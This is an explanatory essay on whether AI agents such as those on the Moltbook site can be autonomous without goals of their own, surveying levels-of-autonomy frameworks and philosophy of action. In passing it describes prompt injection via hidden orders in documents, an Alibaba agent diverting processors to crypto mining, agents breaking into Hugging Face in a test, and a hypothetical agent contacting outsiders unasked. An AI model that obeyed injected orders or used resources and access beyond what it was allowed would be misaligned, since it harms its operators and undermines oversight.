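# Whether AI agents without goals or intentions of their own can act autonomously

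## The claim about Moltbook and the meanings of autonomy

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained to produce text) that other software runs in a loop and gives tools, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Developers, journalists and many researchers call such agents autonomous. Others object that a program without goals or intentions of its own cannot be autonomous, even if it can work unsupervised. The two sides disagree partly about how agents work and partly because "autonomous" has several meanings. The answer matters for judging how much risk agents pose and who is responsible for what they do.

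Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and became a very public test case for this argument. People could visit as spectators. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program released the previous November that can manage a person's email, calendar and purchases. Within days, the site had more than 1.6 million registered agents and 7.5 million posts and replies, some of them about consciousness, the agents' human "handlers", and a newly invented religion with lobster-themed gods. Mohana Basu reported on the site in Nature on 6 February, under the headline "OpenClaw AI chatbots are running amok". One of the researchers in her article was Barbara Barbosa Neves, a sociologist at the University of Sydney.

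Shimabukuro (2026), whose commentary on the article was written with help from the chatbots Grok and Claude, reports that Neves saw Moltbook as a form of human-AI collaboration and not as pure AI agency. This was because people had settled much of the agents' behaviour beforehand, by picking the underlying language model and assigning a personality such as "friendly helper". *Boty tworzą nowe religie. Niepokojący eksperyment*, a Polish account of the same research from Spider's Web, similarly notes that a person chose the model behind every bot's utterance, set its parameters and described its character. Spider's Web adds, without attributing the point to Neves, that the models have no desires, fears or goals of their own. A similar commentary from WBUR (2026) uses human control behind the scenes to distinguish an "agentic" system, which does tasks for a person, from an autonomous one. On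 that view, real autonomy "remains both a myth and a marketing ploy".

Remarks like these conflate two arguments. The first, the argument from missing goals, is that being autonomous means acting on one's own goals or intentions, and AI agents have none, so they are not autonomous on Moltbook or anywhere else. The second, the argument from the human share, is that people choose the model, the personality and the instructions, and an activity people have shaped this much is something they and the system do together, so what happened on Moltbook was collaboration.

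The argument that agents lack goals and the argument that people direct them are independent. An employee has goals but still works to her manager's brief, and a system with goals could likewise remain under heavy human direction. Conversely, a program with no goals in any rich sense could run for months after its owner forgot about it, with no human involvement after installation. The two arguments also need different evidence. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) concludes that people drove the site's most widely shared stories, but this is a finding about human involvement, not about whether the models have goals. The arguments are even in some tension, since collaboration in its more demanding sense requires two parties with a common aim, and an agent without goals has no aim to share.

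### How an AI agent works

A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text. It cannot open files or send mail. The software around it gives the model a task and a description of the available tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the software executes the request and adds the result to the model's next input. As Shaanan Cohney, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Melbourne, describes it in Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, the model treats the result of a program as though the user had typed it, generates another response, and repeats the cycle until its output marks the task as complete. One instruction can lead to dozens of these rounds.

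Instructions and results both reach the model as text, so an agent cannot reliably tell its operator's wishes from a sentence in somebody's email. The operator is the person or organisation that sets an agent up, instructs it and can stop it. Spider's Web describes an attack that exploits this weakness, known as prompt injection, in which someone hides an order in a document or web page and an agent without adequate safeguards may carry it out as part of its job. An agent may therefore be serving a stranger's goal at a given moment.

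OpenClaw packages the loop for people to run on their own machines. *Agents Unleashed* lists its components, which show where humans make decisions. The user picks the model. In early 2026 the defaults were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, though models from Google, OpenAI and several Chinese developers also worked. Standing instructions are stored in files that persist between sessions. TOOLS.md describes the tools the agent can use, and HEARTBEAT.md specifies when and how it should connect with other applications. Both the user and the agent can edit these files, so the instructions in force in March may no longer be the ones the operator wrote in February. This makes it harder to say who wrote an agent's instructions.

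The tools come largely as "skills", which Fortune (2026) likens to apps or plugins for reading files, browsing the web or running commands. An ordinary app runs when a person opens it, whereas OpenClaw itself selects when to use a skill. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned in the same article that careless permission settings can give an agent more authority than its user realises.

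These agents look self-propelled mostly because of their heartbeat, the feature that wakes them at regular intervals. A chatbot waits for a message, but an OpenClaw agent may read, post or send something when it wakes, even if nobody has messaged it that day. Li used this regularity to sort Moltbook's posts, since an agent left alone posts at a steady rhythm and human prompting disturbs it. The agent's initiative is built into the product. Krebs on Security (2026) describes OpenClaw as software built to act on its user's behalf from what it knows about the user's life and its "understanding of what you want done". An unprompted action is therefore one that no message triggered just beforehand, though somebody may well have asked for it in a general way weeks earlier.

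### Agency, goals and intentions

The terms in this debate are easy to misread, starting with "agency." Chai and Railton (2026), a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, define it as the capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents, a definition that doesn't mention a mind. Many philosophers require more. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) sort the positions into three views. On the intentional view, acting requires beliefs and desires. The non-intentional view also counts things like jumping up to dance when the music starts. The hierarchical view reserves a higher grade of agency for those who can reflect on their own desires. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set all three aside for engineering purposes, noting that a robot can cross a room and do complicated things in it without having beliefs about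 the room that resemble a person's.

A goal, in the minimal sense, is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised towards, so that the behaviour changes when something blocks its route. An assigned goal comes from a developer, an operator or a user. A subgoal is a goal that a system adopts only because it serves another goal, as finding a ladder serves changing a light bulb. A final goal serves no further goal.

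An intention is more than a goal in this sense, because it is a commitment to bring something about, and it guides planning and action. Someone who intends to be in Leeds on Friday, for example, books the train and turns down other invitations for that day. A thermostat has a target temperature, but few people would say it is committed to reaching it.

In philosophy, "intentionality" means the property of being about something, which is different from having an intention. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and so is the sight of rain on the window, but neither commits anyone to doing anything. Intentions also have intentionality, since one always intends something. A system without intentionality would therefore have no intentions, but a system without intentions might still have states that are about the world. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI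 Agents*, instead use "intentionality" to mean the presence of a reason behind an action. They grant that some people deny that artificial agents have any true intention, and for practical purposes they let "intention" mean any "impetus for action".

The argument from missing goals could therefore rest on any of several premises, some much stronger than others. The claim that AI agents have no goals at all is hard to reconcile with the ordinary use of "agent", because pursuing goals is part of what makes something an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not count an entity that pursues no goal as an agent, so the argument has to depend on the words "of their own". An agent may have a goal in the thin sense and pursue it persistently even though the goal belongs to somebody else.

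### Three senses of autonomy

Autonomy divides in a similar way, as an invented case shows. A volunteer who maintains a free software project sets up an agent and tells it to keep the project's inbox clear. The heartbeat wakes the agent at three in the morning. It finds forty unread messages about the same installation error, all from people who had followed a tutorial on the website of a woman the maintainer has never met. The agent answers the messages, then searches for the woman's address and writes to ask her to correct the faulty line. Nobody told it to contact outsiders, and the maintainer doesn't learn that it did until breakfast.

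*Autonomy of operation* means working for a time without human intervention. The agent had it, because the maintainer was asleep. If he had stayed awake and approved each message, the agent would have had much less of this autonomy, even if it had sent the same email.

*Autonomy of means* is choosing one's own methods and subgoals in pursuit of a goal that somebody else may have assigned. The agent had this as well. The maintainer wanted a clear inbox and left the method open, and the agent's own processing produced the subgoal of getting the tutorial corrected. Saying that a program "chose" a method can mean just that its output, rather than a person's instruction, determined the method. It need not imply anything about the program's inner life.

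*Autonomy of ends* is acting on final goals that one has originated or endorsed oneself, and the story contains no sign of it. The agent sent the email to help clear the inbox, a goal that came from the maintainer. The email may have startled the woman who received it, but her surprise is evidence only about the means the agent used to pursue that goal.

The case would look different if the maintainer withdrew the instruction and the agent kept looking for mistakes in other people's tutorials, neglecting the tasks he had since given it. The agent would then seem to have correct tutorials as a final goal. But a stray line in one of the editable instruction files or a habit left over from training could cause the same behavior, and it is a philosophical question whether a final goal acquired in this way is the agent's own.

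Vague instructions blur the line between means and ends. "Keep the inbox clear" could mean sending every sender a proper reply or reducing the number of messages. An agent that acts on the second reading has chosen more than a means, because it has decided part of what the goal is. But a person gave it the goal, and sensible assistants routinely interpret vague instructions in this way.

Real agents behave like the one in the example, though usually less dramatically. A writer for Scientific American's *OpenClaw* forwarded voice memos to an agent named Cy and asked for transcripts. The agent downloaded transcription software from the code-sharing site GitHub, installed it, transcribed the memos and saved the text on the writer's desktop. The agent determined how to reach the goal the writer had set, and that included installing new software on the writer's computer.

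The argument from missing goals supports a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. If its premises are true, agents lack autonomy of ends, but they could still work unattended and pick their own methods, both of which can be observed directly. The argument from the human share depends on when people are involved. People choose a model and write a personality before the agent runs, and they can be completely absent afterwards. In *The emergent societal implications of AI agent swarms*, Reid describes this order on Moltbook, where personalities and tasks are set first and agents later interact independently of humans. These earlier choices help explain what an agent does, but they reduce its autonomy of operation or of means only where people also intervene while it runs, for example by dictating or vetoing posts.

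### Engineering definitions and levels of autonomy

Computer scientists have mostly used the word in the first two senses. One of their best-known definitions does not require autonomy of ends either, although its wording can suggest that it does. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared about a dozen definitions then in circulation and proposed their own. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is situated within an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, "in pursuit of its own agenda", so as to affect what it senses later. The agenda must be inside the system, but it may consist of evolved drives, as in people and animals, or of goals "designed in by some other agent", as in software. They accepted that a thermostat therefore qualifies. A payroll program does not qualify, because its output does not normally affect its later input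 and it runs once and stops, not because of who set its purpose.

Other definitions of the period are more explicit. Pattie Maes of MIT wrote of agents that realise the goals or tasks "for which they are designed", and the British computer scientist Michael Wooldridge wrote of autonomous action to meet "design objectives". Sardinha applied Wooldridge's definition to Moltbook in *A falsa polêmica das "redes sociais" de agentes de IA*. He explained that autonomy in this technical sense means that the system can select its next action without direct human intervention, that it has nothing to do with consciousness, intention or will, and that agents do not "want" anything. Sardinha thus accepts the main premise of the argument from missing goals but still calls the agents autonomous, while the WBUR commentary considers similar facts and does not use the word. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026),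 who analysed 361,605 posts by 47,241 Moltbook agents in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, also call those agents autonomous. They and Neves can both be right if they mean independence from step-by-step control and she means something closer to self-government.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) report in *Defining AI Agents* that the field still lacks a standard definition of "agent", and they quote two leading developers who stress different things. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which combines unattended work with an assigned goal. Anthropic says the models keep control over "how they accomplish tasks", which is almost a definition of autonomy of means. Neither description includes the agent deciding what the tasks should be.

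Two recent frameworks divide autonomy into levels. Feng and colleagues define it as the degree to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and name each level after the user's remaining role. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars to measure what a system can do without its "principal", the person or entity that directs it. The two scales share most of their numbers, but the levels paired in each row of the table are only roughly equivalent.

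| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: the system's independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no such level) | None; it acts only as the principal dictates |
| 1 | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for help | One automated task; direct oversight of the rest |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point | A range of tasks, with the principal ready to take control |
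| 3 | Consultant: supplies feedback and preferences | Most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Approver: removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them |
| 5 | Observer: reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | All tasks, without oversight or control |

("Operator" at level 1 is Feng and colleagues' term for a user who drives the work step by step, which is narrower than the usual sense of someone who sets an agent up and can stop it.)

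The maintainer's inbox illustrates the user roles. At level 1 he reads the mail himself and the agent suggests replies. At level 3 the agent shows him a plan, and he can say that he would rather not trouble strangers. At level 4 it asks for his approval before writing to the woman, provided that he or the agent has classed such letters as consequential. Feng and colleagues list the reliable detection of consequential actions among the unsolved problems of that level. At level 5 he finds the letter in a log after it has been sent. The goal is his at every level, but the levels differ in when, and whether, he could have intervened.

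Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from decisions about capability. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which in their usage grows with the tools an agent can use. An agent that can only operate a calculator, but does so all day in the background, has high autonomy and low agency, while one with many tools that keeps asking for feedback is the reverse. To measure autonomy, they propose that evaluators run an agent on a set of tasks with no help, then with approvals only, then with advice, and so on until it passes a threshold of success. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. Because the evaluators supply the tasks, an agent could reach the highest level without ever having set itself a task.

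Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is similar. They describe autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and a system has more of it when oversight is less frequent or weaker. They therefore regard level 5 as undesirable unless the system's reach is wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and its alignment is robust. They give a Waymo self-driving car a 4 for autonomy, though its passenger chooses the destination. They give AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, a 3, though its makers gave it its only goal, to win.

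Their framework does include self-generated goals, but on a separate scale that grades the complexity of goals from 0 to 5. An agent at level 4 can break a complex goal into many subgoals and balance them against one another. An agent can generate "its own goal structures in an unbounded way" only at level 5, and none of their four examples, the most recent a language model from 2024, scored above 4. Level 5 also covers interpreting underspecified objectives, which the inbox example separates from generating goals. An agent that worked out for itself what the maintainer meant by "clear" would meet that part of the description, even though the goal it served was entirely the maintainer's.

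## Philosophical arguments: does autonomy require goals of one's own?

An agent can reach the top of an engineering scale while pursuing a goal that someone else gave it. Several philosophers and social scientists would refuse to call that autonomy. They argue in different ways, but most of their arguments support some step of the following reasoning:

1. Whatever acts autonomously acts on final goals of its own.
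2. A final goal is an agent's own only if the agent originated it or has endorsed it.
3. AI agents did not originate their final goals, which came from developers, operators and users.
4. AI agents have not endorsed those goals either.
5. Therefore AI agents do not act autonomously.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject at least one premise. The first premise is true of autonomy of ends, but not of autonomy of operation or of means. A definition of autonomy cannot settle whether the other premises are true, because that depends mainly on what makes a goal one's own and whether a language model can endorse a goal as a person can.

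### Acting for reasons

A more basic objection is that AI agents do not act at all. It draws on the standard theory of action. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) give the standard definition of agency as the capacity to act intentionally. The theory behind this definition goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963).

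Anscombe held that someone acts intentionally if we can ask her why she did it and expect her reason as the answer. Suppose a man knocks a cup off a table because a face at the window made him jump. He can name the cause of his movement, but he had no reason for it, so he did not knock the cup off intentionally. Davidson added that a reason is a kind of cause, consisting of a desire, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief about how to satisfy it. Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, gives the example of taking coffee from a cupboard, where the desire for a cup of coffee and the belief that the coffee is in there together cause the action.

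For an action to be intentional, the agent's desire and belief must also cause it in the right way. In a later example of Davidson's, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief cause his hand to open, but he does not open it intentionally.

The inbox agent that wrote to a stranger about her faulty tutorial is a hard case for this theory. Its log might contain the sentence "Correcting the tutorial will stop these messages", followed by the letter. On the standard theory, that sentence is a reason only if the model represented the outcome as desirable and that representation led it to write the letter. But the model might instead have generated the sentence because similar sentences tend to precede such letters in its training text. Reading the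 log cannot show which happened, so researchers have turned to experiments on the models themselves.

Another problem with the theory, Popa points out, is that if agency requires mental representations, animals lack it along with AI systems. She also notes that the theory fits some skilled human action badly. Most people would sooner give up the theory than deny that a hunting fox is an agent. Its defenders can answer that foxes do represent what they are hunting. But they must then define representation, and the less their definition requires, the more likely a language model is to meet it.

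The phrase "goals of one's own" can mean goals that an agent *has*, as states inside it that guide what it does, or goals that *come from* it. Davidson's theory requires only the first. An employee who files a report only because her manager asked for it still has a reason and acts intentionally. So even if the theory is right, it can support the claim that an AI agent without desires does not really act, but not the claim that an agent with assigned goals lacks autonomy.

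### Endorsing one's own desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that being a person takes more than having desires. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a drink, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's desires. He was most interested in people who want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. His best-known example compares two addicts who each crave a drug and also want to stay off it. The unwilling addict does not want the craving to move him, so when he gives in, he acts on a desire he rejects. The other addict does not care which desire moves him. Frankfurt called such a creature a "wanton", and he counted animals and very young children as wantons too.

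Frankfurt's theory is the main source of what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the hierarchical view of agency. It also explains why an agent might own a goal it did not originate. A woman whose parents pushed her into nursing may come to value the work, and it would be odd to say that her devotion to her patients still belongs to her parents. But an AI agent seems to be at best what Frankfurt calls a wanton, because even if it has desires, nothing obvious in it corresponds to caring which of them prevails.

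Critics soon noticed a regress. If a first-order desire is mine because a second-order desire supports it, something must make the second-order desire mine, and a third-order desire would need the same explanation. The regress is a practical problem for AI because a developer could train a model to report that it values being helpful and to correct itself whenever it drifts from that aim. The model would then have something that works rather like endorsement, but the developer would have put it there.

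Frankfurt thought that how a person came to identify with a desire made no difference to her autonomy. Others, including Alfred Mele, hold that someone who acquired her values through manipulation is not autonomous, however wholeheartedly she now holds them. Training resembles manipulation in that the developer selects the model's values and the model has no earlier ones with which to resist. But small children also have few values with which to resist their parents, and most grow up to be autonomous.

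The premise that AI agents have not endorsed their goals is open to question. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) treats agency, self-awareness and theory of mind (the ability to attribute mental states to others) as necessary conditions for being a person. He finds the evidence on whether current systems meet them "surprisingly inconclusive", and suggests that an AI person might not have the fixed goals that researchers usually assume. Endorsing a goal requires at least some self-awareness, so if it is unclear whether models are self-aware, it is also unclear whether they can endorse goals.

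A less demanding test of ownership is whether the agent cares about the outcome. *Desire homuncularism* draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that "real caring" marks out the systems to which we should attribute minds, and adds that a system indifferent to its goals seems more like a tool. By this test, animals have goals of their own even if they don't reflect on them. A fox has no opinion about its hunger, but it is worse off if it does not eat. It is hard to see how the inbox agent would be worse off if the inbox stayed full. An agent can be very persistent without having anything at stake, so someone watching it work through the night could easily mistake persistence for caring.

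### Human goals and subgoals

Popa argues more directly that the goals of AI systems belong to people. She accepts that such systems can be autonomous and grants them a minimal kind of agency. But she claims that this agency exists only because of human goals, which she therefore calls "constitutive".

Popa begins by separating two things that engineers call autonomy. A system may run without human intervention, like a chatbot that picks from a fixed stock of replies, or it may pursue goals, and perhaps set some, while adjusting to its environment. Only the second kind raises the question of agency, and she says engineers rarely specify whose goals such a system is pursuing. She then borrows a definition of minimal agency from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in which an agent is distinguishable from its environment, does something by itself in that environment, and does so according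 to a goal or norm. Animals meet the last condition through survival and reproduction, even if they cannot represent those goals to themselves. AI systems meet it through the problems that people built them to solve, so without that human purpose they would have no norm and would not be agents.

Popa's main example is a program that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to recognise certain messages as warning signs, although nobody gave it a list of them, and responds by suggesting a helpline. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. Popa thinks a full explanation of this caution must include the designers' aim of encouraging people to seek help, as well as the workings of the software. The program may form subgoals along the way, but these serve the goals its designers set.

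The same reasoning applies to any chain of subgoals. A thermostat switches on the boiler to bring the room to 20 degrees so that the people in it are comfortable. The thermostat itself does not benefit from the warmth. Similarly, every step the inbox agent took served the maintainer's wish for less mail. On this view, however long the chain is, it ends with something a person wants, and without that person the earlier steps would be pointless.

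The argument conflates the reason a system exists with the outcome it pursues. The two can differ, as they do in human beings. Natural selection gave people a taste for sugar and an interest in sex because both helped their ancestors to reproduce. People now drink diet cola and use contraception, and nobody concludes that they are really pursuing reproduction. Popa's answer to this comparison is that evolution only appears to have purposes, whereas the designers of an AI system really do have them, so human goals, unlike an AI system's, have no other possible owner.

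Upbringing is a better comparison, because parents do have purposes. Suppose a couple want their daughter to take over the farm, and they succeed in raising her to love farming. Her parents deliberately gave her this goal, but it is still hers. Chai and Railton note that people acquire most of their goals through social learning. In van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's (2024) model of agency, an agent's history, its repertoire of possible behaviour and its environment always influence both its actions and its goals. If outside influence were enough to make a goal someone else's, hardly anybody would have goals of their own. Unlike the mental health program, the daughter can ask herself whether she wants to farm, and might decide that she does not. This is a difference in endorsement, which Popa's argument from the origin of goals does not capture.

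Popa also takes her position further than the evidence about current systems requires. If scientists one day made artificial life forms that could reproduce, she writes, the goals of the research project would still explain the offspring and their behaviour. If the scientists had died a thousand years ago and nobody remembered the project, their goals would still explain how the creatures came to exist, but it would be strange to insist that a creature looking for food was pursuing those goals.

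Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland reach a similar conclusion about today's systems for a different reason. According to Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), their book *The Emergent Mind* says that AI systems "generally lack goal systems of their own" and that the goals organising their behaviour belong "largely" to the people who choose the training data and rewards. Human brains have systems that let a goal shape planning and reasoning, sometimes for a decade or more. Suri thinks engineers could eventually make AI more autonomous by building in something comparable. On Popa's view, that would change little, because people would have built the new goal system too. Suri and McClelland's claim is easier to test than Popa's because it concerns a missing component, but later systems could also more easily make it outdated.

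Training may also produce goals that nobody chose. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for the tendency of models to act as though they had goals of their own, and cites an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that diverted Alibaba's processors to mining cryptocurrency. If training did give an agent such a goal, its developers, operators and users would not have intended all of its final goals, but the agent would not necessarily be autonomous with respect to its ends. For example, a person who develops a compulsion after a head injury has a goal that nobody gave him, but he may regard it as alien.

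### Originating goals and refusing tasks

In Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (2026), Enrique Fernández-Macías, a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, defines agency as "the capacity to originate own goals." His test is whether a system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. He concludes that AI agents are sophisticated instruments with no real agency. But he also says that they carry out complex tasks with a high degree of autonomy, so his disagreement with people who call agents autonomous is smaller than it first appears. He denies that agents have autonomy of ends, in the sense used here.

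One objection is that people also carry out tasks they did not choose, yet they are still agents. A soldier digs a trench where his officer tells him to, and an accountant prepares the tax return of a client she dislikes. Fernández-Macías replies that the ability to refuse is what matters, even if someone never uses it. A person who obeys an absurd or unethical order has to overcome something in himself, such as his judgement or discomfort. AI systems have nothing to overcome, he argues, because they have no ends that an assigned goal could conflict with.

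Fernández-Macías's reply deals with the soldier and the accountant, but it makes the test circular. Refusal was supposed to reveal whether a system has ends of its own. He assumes that AI systems have none and uses that assumption to explain why their obedience differs from ours. He also discounts actual refusals. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in 2026, a few declined to take part and called the attack unethical. He attributes this to statistical variation, since the same models refused in some runs and joined in others. No behaviour could pass the test if compliance is evidence against agency and refusal is dismissed as noise.

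He could repair it by saying in advance which refusals would count. Inconsistency alone does not disqualify a refusal, because people are inconsistent too. An employee who is tired on Friday may agree to something she would have refused on Monday. A principled refusal depends on what is wrong with the request, so it persists when the request is reworded and stops when the objectionable feature is removed. Experimenters could check whether models refuse harmless tasks as often as harmful ones, in which case it would be fair to call their refusals random.

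Even a consistent refusal might not show what Fernández-Macías wants it to. Developers train models to turn down certain requests, so the values behind a refusal may be the developer's. An agent can also refuse one person's goal for the sake of another's. If the inbox agent ignores an email ordering it to forward the maintainer's passwords, it refuses a task in order to serve the goals that the maintainer gave it. The refusal shows that two goals conflicted, but it doesn't show that either was the agent's own. Conversely, a person with goals of her own may never have reason to refuse a task if her job suits those goals perfectly.

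*The architectural gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to think that task performance and refusal depend on a common ability. An instruction is a stand-in for what the person giving it wants, and a capable system must be able to notice when a stand-in fails to match what it stands for. According to the post, training can affect which cases the system flags, but cannot give it this ability for its tasks without also giving it the ability for its instructions. The argument is theoretical, not experimental, but if it is right, agents that are good at spotting a badly designed task already have part of what they would need to question an order.

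Fernández-Macías also writes that real agents would have tried to break out of their test environment to be free, instead of persisting with absurd tasks. This assumes that anything with goals of its own would value freedom above finishing the work. But some people choose to spend years on mathematical problems that turn out to have no solution.

The defensible part of the refusal test is that an agent should be able to turn down a goal because of something it values, which is close to Frankfurt's demand for endorsement. A boy whom an armed group has indoctrinated since infancy may be unable even to consider disobeying. He would fail this test, and we might well deny that his ends are his own. But if he crosses a forest alone for three days and finds his own way around a patrol, he has operated without supervision and chosen his own means, and his inability to refuse did not help the patrol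 stop him.

### Definitions based on behaviour

The main opposing strategy is to define agency without reference to goals or mental states, as Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders did in "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004). They begin with a "level of abstraction", a set of observable features, each with a defined range of possible values. The same thing can look quite different at different levels. For example, a passenger might describe a train by its arrival times, while an engineer might describe it by its loads and pressures.

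As Popa summarises their account, a system is an agent at a given level if it has three features there:

- *Interactivity:* the system and its environment affect each other.
- *Autonomy:* the system can operate by itself, without outside influence.
- *Adaptability:* the system learns from its earlier interactions.

Suppose we can observe only the messages entering and leaving the maintainer's account. At that level, the inbox agent responds to mail, sometimes writes when nobody has written to it, and changes its habits over the weeks, so it has all three features. Now suppose we can also observe the timer that wakes it, its stored files and the numerical weights of the language model. We can then see that the unprompted messages result from a timer and an instruction. The weights stay the same, and the agent "learns" only because the software adds lines to a text file. At this more detailed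 level, the same agent looks much less autonomous and adaptable.

Critics object that Floridi and Sanders's chosen level of abstraction leaves out what matters. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that an account of moral agency must consider that people design artificial systems and that these systems perform their functions in a social setting. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf added in 2008 that the designer's intentions constrain a system's behaviour even at levels where nobody can see those intentions. Both points are sound when the question is who bears responsibility, but they matter less when it is only whether a system will keep running and sending messages while its owner is asleep. Floridi and Sanders can answer that practical question without mentioning goals, but because their definition doesn't include goals among the things to observe, it cannot be used to show that an agent's goals are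 its own.

Floridi later took a more radical view of language models. Maud van Lier, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz, quotes him as saying that we have separated the ability to act "from the need to be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". He calls the resulting systems "intelligence-free agents". Van Lier disputes this view, and the threshold that she and Muñoz-Gil set for artificial agents includes goals. Floridi's description captures the practical effects of these systems well, since a letter affects its recipient in the same way whether or not its sender understood it. But someone who thinks that acting *means* doing something for a reason will say that Floridi is mistaking effects for actions.

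Opponents of behavioural definitions of agency often bring up the thermostat. Franklin and Graesser accept that their definition counts it as an agent. An ordinary thermostat does not meet Floridi and Sanders's definition, at least as a householder would observe it, because it switches only in response to temperature and its rule never changes. A newer model that learns when the family gets up and starts heating beforehand comes much closer. Anyone who finds it absurd to call the newer model an agent has to add a condition to the definition.

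*Agency from a causal perspective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the most important feature of agency is adaptation, meaning that goal-directed agents do things for reasons. This condition does not mention consciousness or the origin of goals. The post treats a thermostat and a person as differing in degree in some respects, since a thermostat can only set a heater's output while a person has many possible actions. One way to test for adaptation is to change what an action leads to. If somebody rewires a heater so that it blows cold air, an ordinary thermostat will keep calling for heat as the room gets colder, whereas a person would soon turn the heater off. If the inbox agent's mail tool began deleting messages instead of sending them, the agent might notice and use another tool. That would be good evidence that it was pursuing an outcome and not just repeating a movement,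 whether the agent or the maintainer had chosen the outcome.

### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance is the most influential way of attributing goals to a system without first looking inside it. It is one of three stances he distinguished for predicting what something will do. We take the physical stance when we use the laws of physics, and the design stance when we assume that the thing will work as its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. We take the intentional stance when we attribute beliefs and desires to it and assume that it will act rationally on them. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it wants to win and has noticed that its queen is in danger. Dennett calls anything that we can reliably predict and explain in this way an intentional system, "whatever its innards" (quoted in Popa).

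*Agents and Philosophy*, an online guide to language-model agents, presents the intentional stance as useful but neutral about whether a system really has mental states. We can say that a thermostat "wants" a certain temperature, or that a language model "believes" Paris is the capital of France, without claiming that either really has such states. Dennett went further. He thought that a system has a belief if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour attributes that belief to it, and that there is nothing more to having one. If he was right, an agent whose conduct we can predict only by attributing goals to it has goals, and the objection that they are not *real* goals has no content.

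The thermostat is less of a problem here than it seems. Saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees predicts nothing we couldn't predict from the dial setting, so the design stance works just as well. The design stance often fails for language models, because even the engineers cannot tell from a model's weights how it will clear an inbox. Defending minimal agency, Popa makes the related point that we can see from a hammer's shape how it serves its purpose, whereas in a system that has learned its task the causal chain is longer and nobody fully understands it.

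Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein reply that such talk of wanting is only a manner of speaking. Georg Henrik von Wright used the term "quasi-teleological" for explanations that seem to cite a purpose but describe a cause. For example, we say that a butterfly has a certain pattern in order to deter predators, but it has the pattern because predators ate more of the butterflies that lacked it. Popa considers the objection that the behaviour of AI systems is purposive only in this sense. A causal explanation of that behaviour is not enough to establish this, however, because human actions also have causal explanations, in terms of nerves and muscles. On Davidson's theory, having the right sort of cause is what makes something an action.

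The stance can also help distinguish an assigned goal from an agent's own. Attributing to the inbox agent a desire for correct tutorials predicts the letter, but it also predicts that the agent will keep correcting tutorials after the maintainer tells it to stop, which it probably will not do. Attributing a desire to do what its operator asks predicts both the letter and the stopping, so it is the better attribution. On this interpretation, following instructions is the agent's final goal, which its developer gave it through training. If the agent kept correcting tutorials after being told to stop, the better attribution would be a goal that nobody assigned, but this would not show that the agent had endorsed that goal.

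Some people would say that these arguments leave out the essential thing, which is experience. The Montreal research consortium IVADO (2026) devoted a symposium session to whether agency requires consciousness or whether behaviour is enough. In *Could AI Have Consciousness That Isn't Human-Like?* (Nautilus, 2026), the University of Sydney philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith says that AI agents can be "cognitively extraordinary, without having the beginnings of an inner life". If he is right, such systems may still work alone and choose clever methods. Consciousness is more likely to matter to whether a system's goals are its own, because it is hard to imagine caring about an outcome without feeling anything.

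### Agency in degrees

If agency comes in degrees, the thermostat no longer forces a choice between admitting everything and admitting only people. Chai and Railton describe an agent by a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system may have to a greater or lesser extent:

- *Representation* of its environment, its own state and the behaviour open to it.
- *Goal-directedness:* having or acquiring goals, and using its resources to reach them.
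- *Expectation:* estimating how valuable each available behaviour would be.
- *Decision-making:* selecting and starting a behaviour on that basis.
- *Planning and self-monitoring* over a sequence of actions.
- *Learning* from the difference between what it expected and what happened.
- *Autonomy:* exercising the other six more or less without external control.

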